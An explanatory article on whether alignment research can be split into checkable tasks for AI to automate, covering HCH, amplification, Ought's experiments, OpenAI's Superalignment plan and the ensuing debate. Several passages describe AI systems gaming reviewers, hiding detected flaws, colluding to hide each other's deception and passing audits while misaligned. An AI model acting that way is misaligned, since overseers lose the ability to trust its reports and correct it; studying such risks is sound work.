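# Can alignment research be split into checkable tasks that AI systems could automate?

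## Splitting hard thinking into small steps: proposals and tests up to 2020

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Researchers design training methods, test models for deception and other misbehaviour, study the computations inside them, and argue about which kinds of system would be safe to build. Several AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of this work.

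One problem with that hope is that the work meant to show whether AI systems can be trusted would come from a system that nobody yet has good reason to trust, so somebody has to check the research. Methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided are usually called scalable oversight. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the aim of scalable oversight as using AI to extend human judgement. One of the oldest ideas in the area is to split hard thinking into steps small enough for a person to follow.

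For alignment research, the idea depends on three conditions. People or machines must be able to divide a research question into smaller ones, someone must be able to check whether each answer is good, and the checked answers must combine into a sound judgement about the original question. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a laboratory might divide a safety investigation into a hundred experiments, verify every one, and still not know whether the model is safe to release.

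### A tree of people

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version of divided thinking. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers her questions exactly as she would if she had the same kind of machine. In effect, she can consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise way to define what a person would conclude with far more capacity for thought than anyone has. HCH is impossible to build, but it serves as a target for practical methods.

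Suppose the question at the top is whether a new training method makes a chatbot less likely to deceive its users. The person at the top does not read the thousands of conversations that the experiment produced. She asks three subquestions, and whoever receives one may divide it again:

- Does the new method make the chatbot less deceptive?
  - Does the test measure deception?
    - Does the scoring rule count honest mistakes as lies?
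    - Do two graders agree on the same fifty conversations?
  - Did the score fall by more than chance would explain?
    - How many conversations did graders mark as deceptive before and after?
    - How much does that number vary when the team repeats the training?
  - Could the chatbot have learned to recognise the test?
    - Do the test questions share wording with the training data?
    - Does the improvement survive on questions that an outsider wrote?

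A few levels further down, the questions are simple enough for a careful stranger to settle in minutes, such as whether a particular answer contradicts a particular document. Each person then combines the replies she receives into one and passes it back up, until the person at the top has three answers and must reach a verdict.

This small tree needs ten people. If every worker asks *b* subquestions and the tree runs *d* levels below the top, the number of workers is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ, which equals (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1). With three subquestions each and two levels, that makes 13 workers. With ten levels it makes 88,573, two thirds of them on the bottom row. If each worked for ten minutes, together they would put more than seven years of full-time work into one question. No worker, including the one at the top, would see more than a fragment of the material.

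### Training a model to replace the tree

No organisation can recruit 88,573 people for every question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training loop in which a model gradually takes the tree's place:

1. A person receives a question, puts a subquestion to the current model, reads its answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer.
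2. A second model learns to predict the person's moves, meaning which subquestions she asks and how she combines the replies. Her own time then no longer limits the process.
3. This imitation of the person, working with copies of the main model, answers a large number of questions.
4. The main model trains on those questions and answers until it can produce in one go what the whole team produced together.

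The teamwork is called amplification, and training a single model to imitate its result is called distillation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to a model M, and training repeatedly pushes M to imitate Amp(M). At the start the model's replies are useless, so the person can answer only what she could answer alone. The model learns to copy those easy answers. With the model handling easy questions, she can answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. Each successful round adds roughly one level to the imaginary tree, and if everything goes well, the final model approximates what Christiano and colleagues call an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

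Training uses the tree of subquestions only to produce examples, so the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route. An inspector can therefore read the steps the team took during training but has no such record of the finished model's reasoning. The 2020 overview adds a partial remedy to the loop, in which the human-and-model team examines the model at intervals during training.

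The loop's central assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The division can be very inefficient and still work, since the model can learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. The training questions must also cover the subquestions that will come up, and when the material is too long for one person to read, she must be able to divide a question without seeing all the material. Errors can build up because a question one level deeper needs several correct subanswers, and in the 2018 experiments accuracy dropped slightly with each added level. There is also no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the person divides questions and combines replies. If she combines them badly, the model will learn to do the same, and nothing in the loop will detect the mistake.

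Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five artificial puzzles. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. This question can be divided by finding where the item is after half the repetitions, then working through the other half from there. A fixed program, rather than a person, divided the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing program, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. The result shows that the loop can be stable, but Christiano and colleagues state that it does not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

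For those, it offers an example and an argument. In the example, someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, divide each of these questions further, and weigh the answers at the end. The argument is that human organisations often outperform individuals. They do, but people in organisations usually know what the project is. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans point out in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that workers on self-contained subtasks might not even know that the problem they are helping to solve is about physics.

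### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to learn whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for individuals who, in the words of its July 2018 update, "don't know the big picture". It called this subject factored cognition.

Its relay experiment ran from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to someone new to it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 puzzles they started. On one puzzle, a faulty line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 people because nobody could both understand the program and find the fault in ten minutes. One participant recalled making the most progress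 when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans drew no firm conclusion, since the players were new to the format and thinly spread, and nobody had run a proper comparison with solo work.

Tree-shaped experiments were also slow. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, most on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. According to Ought's December 2018 update, a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided.

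In 2019 Ought switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of finished answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku. If experts or machines can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from fragments. The trees of subquestions for any interesting task had also grown enormous. In the new design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters questioned two experts who had read a whole text, one honest and one trying to mislead. Every question the judge asked went to another judge in the same position. These trees also grew large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without reaching an answer to the top-level question. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

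Its last and most careful experiment fixed the whole argument in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations intended to undermine each step. Judges saw one step and never the review. They estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, or how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

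At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined these people's estimates and called the step valid if the result passed a threshold. They then applied a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim as true only if every step in its argument was valid. The main dataset had 2,722 judgements across 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

| Depth | What judges saw | Judgements | Claims classified correctly | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted |
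|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 826 | 28 of 51 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 1 | The claim with quotations | 344 | 33 of 51 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 2 | One step of an argument with subclaims | 1,552 | 34 of 49 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

(The accuracy figures for depths 0 and 1 include two trees that the researchers left out at depth 2.)

Evidence helped the judges, who did no better than chance when they saw only the claim. At depth 2, the method accepted just one false claim. But adding subclaims to quotations produced only one more correct verdict, and Saunders and colleagues do not treat the two depths as different.

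The numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the team chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth. At depth 2 the chosen setting took the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates and a threshold of 23%. In practice this gives the most sceptical judge of each step a veto, and makes the outcome depend on how many judges a step had, which the team had not held constant. Three other settings in the write-up gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. The lowest came from an ordinary choice, taking the median judge and requiring 75% confidence. The results varied with the setting because judges disagreed a great deal about the same step.

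The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The claim looks more likely than not from those quotations alone, but the full review makes clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. One of the activists, for example, is a college graduate. According to the write-up, the probability of the claim in cases like this is above 60% given the quotation and below 10% given the full text. The honest expert could not show the judge why the claim was false, because a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters and the clues were scattered through a review that could be 5,000 characters long.

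The error in that example could happen without any judge making a mistake, because dividing the task removed the evidence. The opposite error also occurred. Two paragraphs of a review can make it clear that the critic admires a film without any one sentence saying so, which leaves no quote to support a true claim.

The same can happen in research. A short excerpt from an experiment may support the conclusion that a model behaves honestly, while the whole experiment, including its choice of test questions, its discarded runs and the odd pattern in its failures, supports the opposite conclusion. If the problem is visible only when all of this is considered together, a judge who sees one step will approve it, and reasonably so given the evidence she has. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later objected more broadly to splitting hard problems into smaller ones.

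Still, the film-review results are weak evidence about research either way. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the study, and were told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. The inferences were short and the whole text fitted on a page, so an expert could supply the right answer after one reading. Alignment research has no comparable source of right answers. But the judges had little training, the rebuttals could only quote, not explain, and the trees stopped at two levels, while the original proposals involve many. A better-run experiment might have produced much better results.

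Ought did not run it. The organisation ended this line of work at the end of 2019, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, and its list of updates shows no later experiment of this kind. It turned to Elicit, a tool that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers find and summarise papers. Ought had used human participants because the language models of 2019 could not do open-ended reasoning. Once models could do small subtasks, its founders thought a product was the natural next step, since working with real users would reveal assumptions that had gone unnoticed in laboratory games. Elicit has since become an independent company.

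### Dividing work among language models

Ought began testing language models while its experiments with people were still running. In 2019 it built a system on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that divided questions needing several facts, searched Google for each piece and combined the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly, which Ought regarded as weak initial evidence that the approach might work. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reported more encouraging results from Ought's later work, which divided the reading of scientific papers into steps such as finding the relevant passage and then answering from it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. However,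 human developers designed the steps and refined them by comparing failures with the correct answers. The paper also cites a 2022 finding about recombining answers. When a model had answered all of a question's subquestions correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

The most striking success came in November 2025. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small, cheap model saw the current position and chose one move. The system kept sampling until one candidate move led every other by *k* votes. If a single sample is right with probability *p*, and there is only one rival answer, the chance of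 completing *s* moves without error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

A model working alone with 99% accuracy per move should fail after about a hundred moves. Requiring the winning move to lead by three votes raises the chance of completing a million moves without an error to roughly one in three, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The model in the experiment was more than 99% accurate per move, and with a required lead of three the system made no errors.

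This was possible because the researchers supplied both the puzzle's strategy and the definition of a step, and because the right answer was the most likely one at each step, as voting requires. They describe finding good divisions automatically as an open question. Voting removes random slips but not shared misreadings, so the team discarded overlong and badly formatted replies, where errors tended to coincide. Ten more judges reading the quotation about "rich kids" would probably have voted for high school. Correlated evidence causes a related difficulty when researchers try to judge a whole AI system.

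Work on long documents comes close to explaining the film-review failures. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates errors that arise because meaning is spread across the parts from errors in combining the partial results. Weaker models reading the parts separately often beat a stronger model reading everything at once, provided the parts are largely independent. When the parts depend heavily on one another, the outcome is determined by how well the partial results are combined. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls the same problem in teams of AI agents a "coordination tax", because a team must compress the history of its work into messages, while a single agent keeps all of it.

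Models can now also propose divisions themselves. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models split long inputs and called further copies on the pieces. They often recovered from a bad first split, but that split still greatly affected the result. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that a large open model could write usable divisions in most cases, though its main tests relied on divisions that people had verified. Dividing a question did not supply facts the model lacked, but it made the model more likely to decline to answer when it lacked them.

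Very little of this tests oversight, where a person has to catch a model's mistakes. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. The closest test since then is the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. In one condition, Google's Gemini model divided each question, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Majority votes of three raters were 62.5% accurate without this help and 64.5% accurate with it.

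Within that small overall rise, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, and rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. The study compared conditions and did not establish that the assistance caused the change, but one of its datasets suggests how it could have. In that dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left the rater nothing to answer in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work and seldom contributed their own. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

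## OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, 2022 to 2024

In 2019 Ought moved from dividing tasks to judging finished answers, partly because judging often seemed easier. In March 2022 Jan Leike, of OpenAI's alignment team, made a similar assumption about alignment research when he proposed that people build an AI system to do the research and concentrate on supervising it. He called this system an alignment MVP, for "minimal viable product", the start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product.

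### The case for a minimal system

Leike's argument has five premises:

1. People can solve only a small share of all problems, and a method for keeping every future AI system aligned may lie outside that share.
2. They do not need such a method yet. They need a system that is aligned well enough to help and that speeds up research on aligning more capable systems. Its discoveries can then make the next system safer, and so on.
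3. This system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel.
4. People can recognise a good alignment proposal more easily than they can think of one, if necessary with help from AI systems they trust.
5. Partial alignment is enough. The system can work without access to the internet, and it can be useful without telling researchers everything it knows.

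The plan depends most on the fourth premise, which researchers have disputed ever since. Leike asked what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person about 500 years of full-time work, so AI systems would have to do most of the sorting, and people would have to check those systems too.

Leike also argued that if people cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, they will have the same trouble with proposals from other people. That is true, but an untrustworthy AI system might submit plausible research designed to give itself power over the reader, which human colleagues rarely do.

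### From a blog post to a company programme

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, set out three lines of work: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. The first was already in use as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a model 100 times larger without this training, although the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. But the method depends on people being able to judge the answers, and OpenAI expected that to fail on tasks such as finding every flaw in a large program.

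The second line of work was meant to fix this, mainly through recursive reward modelling. A model learns to help a person evaluate work. The person and the model together then train a more capable system, which can help evaluate harder work. This resembles Christiano's loop, except that the model helps the person judge answers. For example, one model wrote chapter summaries so that people who had not read a book could judge a summary of the whole. Another criticised its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. This is good evidence that models can help people judge summaries, but summaries are much easier to judge than research.

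OpenAI also listed ways the approach could fail. An assistant's subtle biases might grow as people relied on it to evaluate other systems. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might also be too dangerous to use unless it was already properly aligned. If so, it would arrive too late to help.

In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. A new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast scale to do the remaining alignment work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

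Soon afterwards, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that the team should know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished building it within three. That would leave about a year to align superintelligence. He had around 20 colleagues on the team and doubted that it would ever exceed 100 people. He gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually working, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the chance of success within the four years at 15%.

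### Which tasks, and who checks them

Leike divided the work into two groups. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second was everything specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the wider industry to automate the first group and wanted his team to concentrate on the second. He also said that experts disagreed a great deal about which directions in alignment were promising. The plan therefore needed reliable judgements on questions that experts disputed.

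He hoped to hand over 99% or 99.9% of all tasks. If people do the remaining 1% or 0.1% at their old speed and spend no time on the rest, output rises by a factor of 100 or 1,000. But if checking a task takes a person 5% as long as doing it, the gain at 99.9% drops from 1,000 to about 20. A much larger gain requires AI systems to do most of the checking as well.

Leike wanted to divide the research into small, self-contained tasks and join them with a general recipe, to avoid building a system with long-term goals of its own. One task might be to suggest follow-up experiments to a paper, and another to write the code for them. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without the big picture. Leike replied that researchers could put the broader goals into the model's instructions. During training, a person could reward a suggestion if it looked better than anything she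 had thought of, without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

This would keep the model's training focused on the short term, but it would also reward suggestions for looking promising. Leike accepted that the system would probably be less capable than one trained on final results, but he thought this mattered little because an automated researcher does not have to compete for customers. He said much less about how to join the pieces, and people following the film-review experiments had already seen how much can be lost in that step.

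He preferred to test checking with planted errors rather than treat experts' opinions as the right answers, because alignment researchers are few and expensive, and they often disagree. Researchers add a subtle flaw to a piece of work, show a person either the original or the flawed version, and count how often the person finds the flaw with and without an AI assistant.

The same material can test the assistant. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell damaged versions from originals, and ask another copy to write critiques. Suppose the first copy is right 90% of the time, but the critiques mention the flaw only 60% of the time. The model then seems able to detect problems it does not report. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap and said a large one would be very worrying. A small gap is less informative, because if a flaw is too subtle for the model to detect,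 both numbers will be low and the gap will be small.

Filan also worried that the process might produce critics whose comments only sounded right. Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions to answer. He proposed training some models to deceive for harmless aims, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and testing whether the checks caught them. He also wanted to keep some checks, such as inspections of a model's internal computations, out of training so that models would not learn to pass them.

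### Mowshowitz's objections and Leike's replies

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for committing resources but was deeply sceptical of the plan. Leike answered several of his points in the comments.

Mowshowitz thought the first step assumed much of the solution. An AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person would be a general intelligence, and OpenAI did not know how to align one. The system's ability would also have to fall within a narrow range, since a weaker system would be useless and a stronger one might be beyond control. Leike replied that models were moving through the human range fairly slowly. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate, and he expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research if they were sufficiently aligned.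 He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers write a crude one by hand and use it to build better ones. The comparison is helpful, but programmers usually notice a bad compiler because programs crash, while bad alignment research might look fine for years.

Mowshowitz also expected errors to accumulate. If system A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, something may get lost each time, as in a game of telephone. Leike said this misdescribed the process. If B suggests a better training technique and people use it on C, people are still aligning C, and they could even use the technique to retrain B. This is a good answer as long as people can judge the technique for themselves. If they accept it because B recommends it, errors can accumulate as Mowshowitz described.

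Another objection was that if developers keep fixing whatever their tests detect, they will end up favouring models whose faults the tests miss. Leike answered that the damage depends on how often developers use a test to choose between models. If a team inspects one model a week and answers only yes or no, it reveals at most one bit of information a week about how to pass. Developers could follow that rule, though they would be tempted to break it near a deadline. Mowshowitz also complained that trying the tests on deliberately misaligned models shows only whether they catch problems somebody has thought of. Leike suggested that AI should be especially good at spotting flaws it had learned to plant, but that does not help with unexpected ones.

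Another risk was that a system close to an alignment MVP might accelerate AI progress more than alignment, as Leike had conceded in 2022. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* called his response confusing. He argued that other people would automate machine-learning research anyway, and that his team was only working out how to make such a system trustworthy enough to use. He told Filan that alignment might even gain more than the rest of the field, because it had fewer people to begin with. That is possible, but a small field could gain more in relative terms and still not finish first.

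Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, had offered a safer example of useful automation, a system that writes mathematical proofs, which a simple program can check. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be useful and asked why, in that case, OpenAI was aiming for a human-level researcher. A proof checker cannot determine which statements are worth proving or whether they describe a real AI system correctly, and Leike most wanted to automate that kind of work.

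*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects more broadly that companies are staking human survival on an untried method for a problem whose difficulty they do not know. Leike's reply to Mowshowitz partly addresses this. He argued that if the smartest people could solve alignment, an equally smart AI system should be able to as well, and if they could not, no purely human plan would work either. This favours his plan over a human research programme with the same deadline, but it does not answer people who would rather delay building such systems.

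Mowshowitz feared that the project would fail and OpenAI would believe it had succeeded. Leike largely shared this concern. He told Filan that he worried less about systems being insufficiently aligned than about nobody knowing how aligned they were while each week of delay cost the company a fortune. OpenAI had said that a solution must include evidence that convinces machine-learning and safety researchers, but it had not said how to combine the results of many different tests into a decision.

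### Two other ways to use early AI systems

Others also hoped to use early AI systems this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later contributed to the Superalignment announcement, wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that something like this approach seemed to be the leading laboratories' best guess, and that Anthropic had broadly similar ideas.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. Magma might use its first powerful systems for alignment research, but also to strengthen computer security or help governments coordinate. Karnofsky put much of his hope in "checks and balances", in which several AI systems with different abilities and incentives look for faults in one another's work.

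Under this arrangement, people have to settle disputes between AI systems rather than find every fault themselves, and they have to know that the systems are not colluding. Karnofsky considered both difficult. The disputes might be too technical for people to follow, and one system might keep quiet about another's deception in return for a later favour. Extra checkers help only if they do not all fail in the same way, as with the voting scheme in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

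Karnofsky also suggested random audits, in which Magma would re-examine work that had passed its normal checks, using perhaps 100 times the usual effort. If an audit found a serious problem, the company should conclude that its methods were failing and look for better ones, instead of just correcting that piece of work. This is a practical way to estimate how much the routine checks miss, although the audits may miss some things too. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in his scenario below 10% or above 90%.

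Nicholas Kees and Janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, wanted humans to stay in charge of the research. They objected that a useful automated researcher needs long-term coherence, reliability and the ability to pursue a goal, all of which a dangerous autonomous system also needs. They added that by the time such a researcher was good enough to be useful, there might be little time left to use it. They preferred to work with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

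The main example in *Cyborgism* was Loom, a program that displays many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The researcher follows the promising branches, cuts off the rest and can go back to any earlier point. She judges each passage as it appears, so she has no finished piece of research to approve at the end. Instead, someone needs to check whether she is really the one directing the work. *Cyborgism* acknowledges that people could build such a system and find that the human was not in control, and that they would be tempted to record her choices and automate them. A person's role can easily shrink, as it did for the raters who mostly reviewed what Gemini had already filled in.

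Kees and Janus admitted that most of their evidence was anecdotal. Their method also requires a person to read along, so it cannot turn a small team into the equivalent of millions of researchers, which was the main attraction of Leike's plan.

### After Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he now leads the Alignment Science team there and argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve.

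Anthropic has since tested AI agents on alignment research. In 2025 it also described a procedure that addresses the validation half of the Superalignment plan. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again, until the model appears well aligned or they change plans after repeated failures. Mowshowitz's objection about selecting for hidden faults applies here too, because each new attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes the audits without being aligned.

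Google DeepMind also plans to use AI systems to oversee AI systems too powerful for people to supervise alone. It thinks developers could plausibly build systems that powerful by 2030, and it favours safeguards that engineers can add quickly to existing training methods.

The companies now talk about automating all of AI research, including alignment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

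## The dispute over whether alignment research can be checked, 2022 to 2025

Leike's plan depended on people being able to recognise good alignment research more easily than they could produce it. When he shared the proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use, commenters attacked and defended that premise. Their comments already contained most of the arguments that the two sides were still using in 2025.

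### Looking right and being right

Wentworth objected that when developers select research that looks promising to a reviewer, they also select for research that fools the reviewer. This is an application of Goodhart's law, which says that when people optimize hard for a measure, it stops tracking what they cared about. Suppose a company trains a model on reviewers' ratings of the model's safety proposals. The model can earn a higher rating by finding a better method, or by describing a poor one so smoothly that nobody asks about a missing experiment. Training rewards both equally, and the second may be easier to learn.

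Christiano replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he said, people can recognise a good result far more easily than produce one. In other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and checking is not much easier than doing the work. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, with some kinds of work much easier to check than others. Wentworth attributed the difference to whether earlier researchers have found robust definitions of the things they study. Such definitions make checking easy, he said, and alignment does not yet have them. Christiano answered that people can also recognise a robust definition more easily than invent one.

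Leike distinguished two versions of his premise. In the strong version, reviewers never accept a bad proposal. They may reject many good ones, which is acceptable because a company can use more computing power to generate others. If this version were true, ordinary training on human feedback would be enough for his first system, but he thought it unlikely. In the weak version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was optimistic about this version, and in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said evaluation is easier than generation for academic research in general, including alignment. But the weak version is only a comparison, so a reviewer could be far better at checking proposals than at inventing them and still approve one bad proposal in ten.

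Another commenter used invented numbers to show how bad things could get. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ of them are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those would actually work. If a system picks at random among the promising ones, the chance that its choice works is

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰

or about one in 10³⁰. To close the gap, the system needs 100 bits of selection for truth, and making proposals look even better provides none of them. Longer reviews would help, but not enough. The thread's rough guess was that 2³⁰⁰ proposals would pass the quick look that a training loop allows, 2²⁰⁰ would survive a month of Christiano's attention, and 2¹⁵⁰ would survive five years of it. Even then, only about one survivor in 10¹⁵ would work.

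Wentworth defended the general form of this argument. He reasoned that each complicated requirement exponentially shrinks the number of documents that qualify, so only a tiny fraction of the documents that look good can be good. Christiano pointed out that the same reasoning applies to human researchers. It implies that almost everything a person could write that looks like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong. The argument also gives much the same result for a novice reviewer as for a brilliant one, which he took as a sign that it leaves out what matters. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to capable people without a conscience.

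Wentworth answered that a person who writes a proposal can see how she arrived at it, so she can trust her reasoning as well as the result. If she shows that reasoning, her readers gain some of the same assurance, because a full line of reasoning is harder to fake than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to make up a human-sounding explanation than to actually reason that way.

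The count is a good argument against searching for whatever impresses reviewers when nothing else steers the search towards the truth, but it has little bearing on a system with a better starting point. One commenter noted that a model trained only to imitate existing alignment research would be no more prone to this problem than the field already is, and could still speed up the work. The risk grows as developers train more heavily for reviewers' approval.

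OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives some idea of how far such training can go before it does harm. One way to optimise a model's output is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that scores best. This moves the model's behaviour away from its starting point by about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* units, called nats. When OpenAI trained models to summarise text, the models typically moved about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, which is as far as keeping the best of about 60,000 answers would move them. An imperfect measure can therefore remain useful through a lot of optimisation. But OpenAI could tell when quality began to fall because it had a better measure to compare against, which alignment researchers often lack.

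One commenter in the thread thought people would accept alignment proposals too readily, because informal arguments often hide flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Christiano replied that good ciphers are clearly easier to recognise than to design, and that attacks on them are easier to recognise than to find. The commenter then asked how experts had learned to recognise a good cipher, and suggested that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, might have taken only a tenth of the effort spent discovering the kinds of attack it must resist. Even then, nobody could prove it secure. Both points seem right. Once a field knows what to test for, checking a new design takes relatively little effort, but alignment researchers are still working out what to test for.

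### A client who cannot tell

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth shifted the focus from the model to its user. He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot make her understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expected people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be like the client, not knowing what they need, which questions to ask or what is coherent.

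Wentworth's example is an employee who asks a language model whether people will be happy with a plan's results. A colleague inspects the model's internal computations and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Wentworth said real mistakes would be subtler.

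The client in this story does not know that anything has gone wrong. Engineers normally improve a product by noticing faults and fixing them, but they can't do this when the faults are invisible. Wentworth thought better software could prevent some mistakes, but its designers would need to know which ones to prevent. His main advice to people who hoped to outsource alignment was therefore to learn more about it themselves, especially the hard parts, and he thought even incomplete knowledge would help.

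Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the post was too hard on its opponents. In her review she argued that people can understand many ideas they could never have invented, because if that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. She added that developers could train a system to explain its answers as usefully as possible. But she warned that nobody could easily test whether this training carried over to alignment research, and that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and receive a reckless plan. She thought outsourcing could be of some use to cautious developers who took one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

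Kosoy's reply weakens the claim that an ignorant client can gain nothing, but it does not solve the problem of failures the client cannot see. Leike's planted errors partly address this problem, because a client who misses half of them at least learns that she is bad at spotting errors.

### When one gap is enough

In 2022, Wentworth had already argued against dividing the research. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, but he thought people who had worked in companies knew that most thinking is hard to divide. The schemes built on HCH would split alignment research into very many subproblems, and a single important one that people cannot divide could make the method fail.

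If each subproblem independently has a 99% chance of being divisible, there is a 37% chance that all 100 subproblems in a project are divisible. With 500 subproblems, the chance is below 1%.

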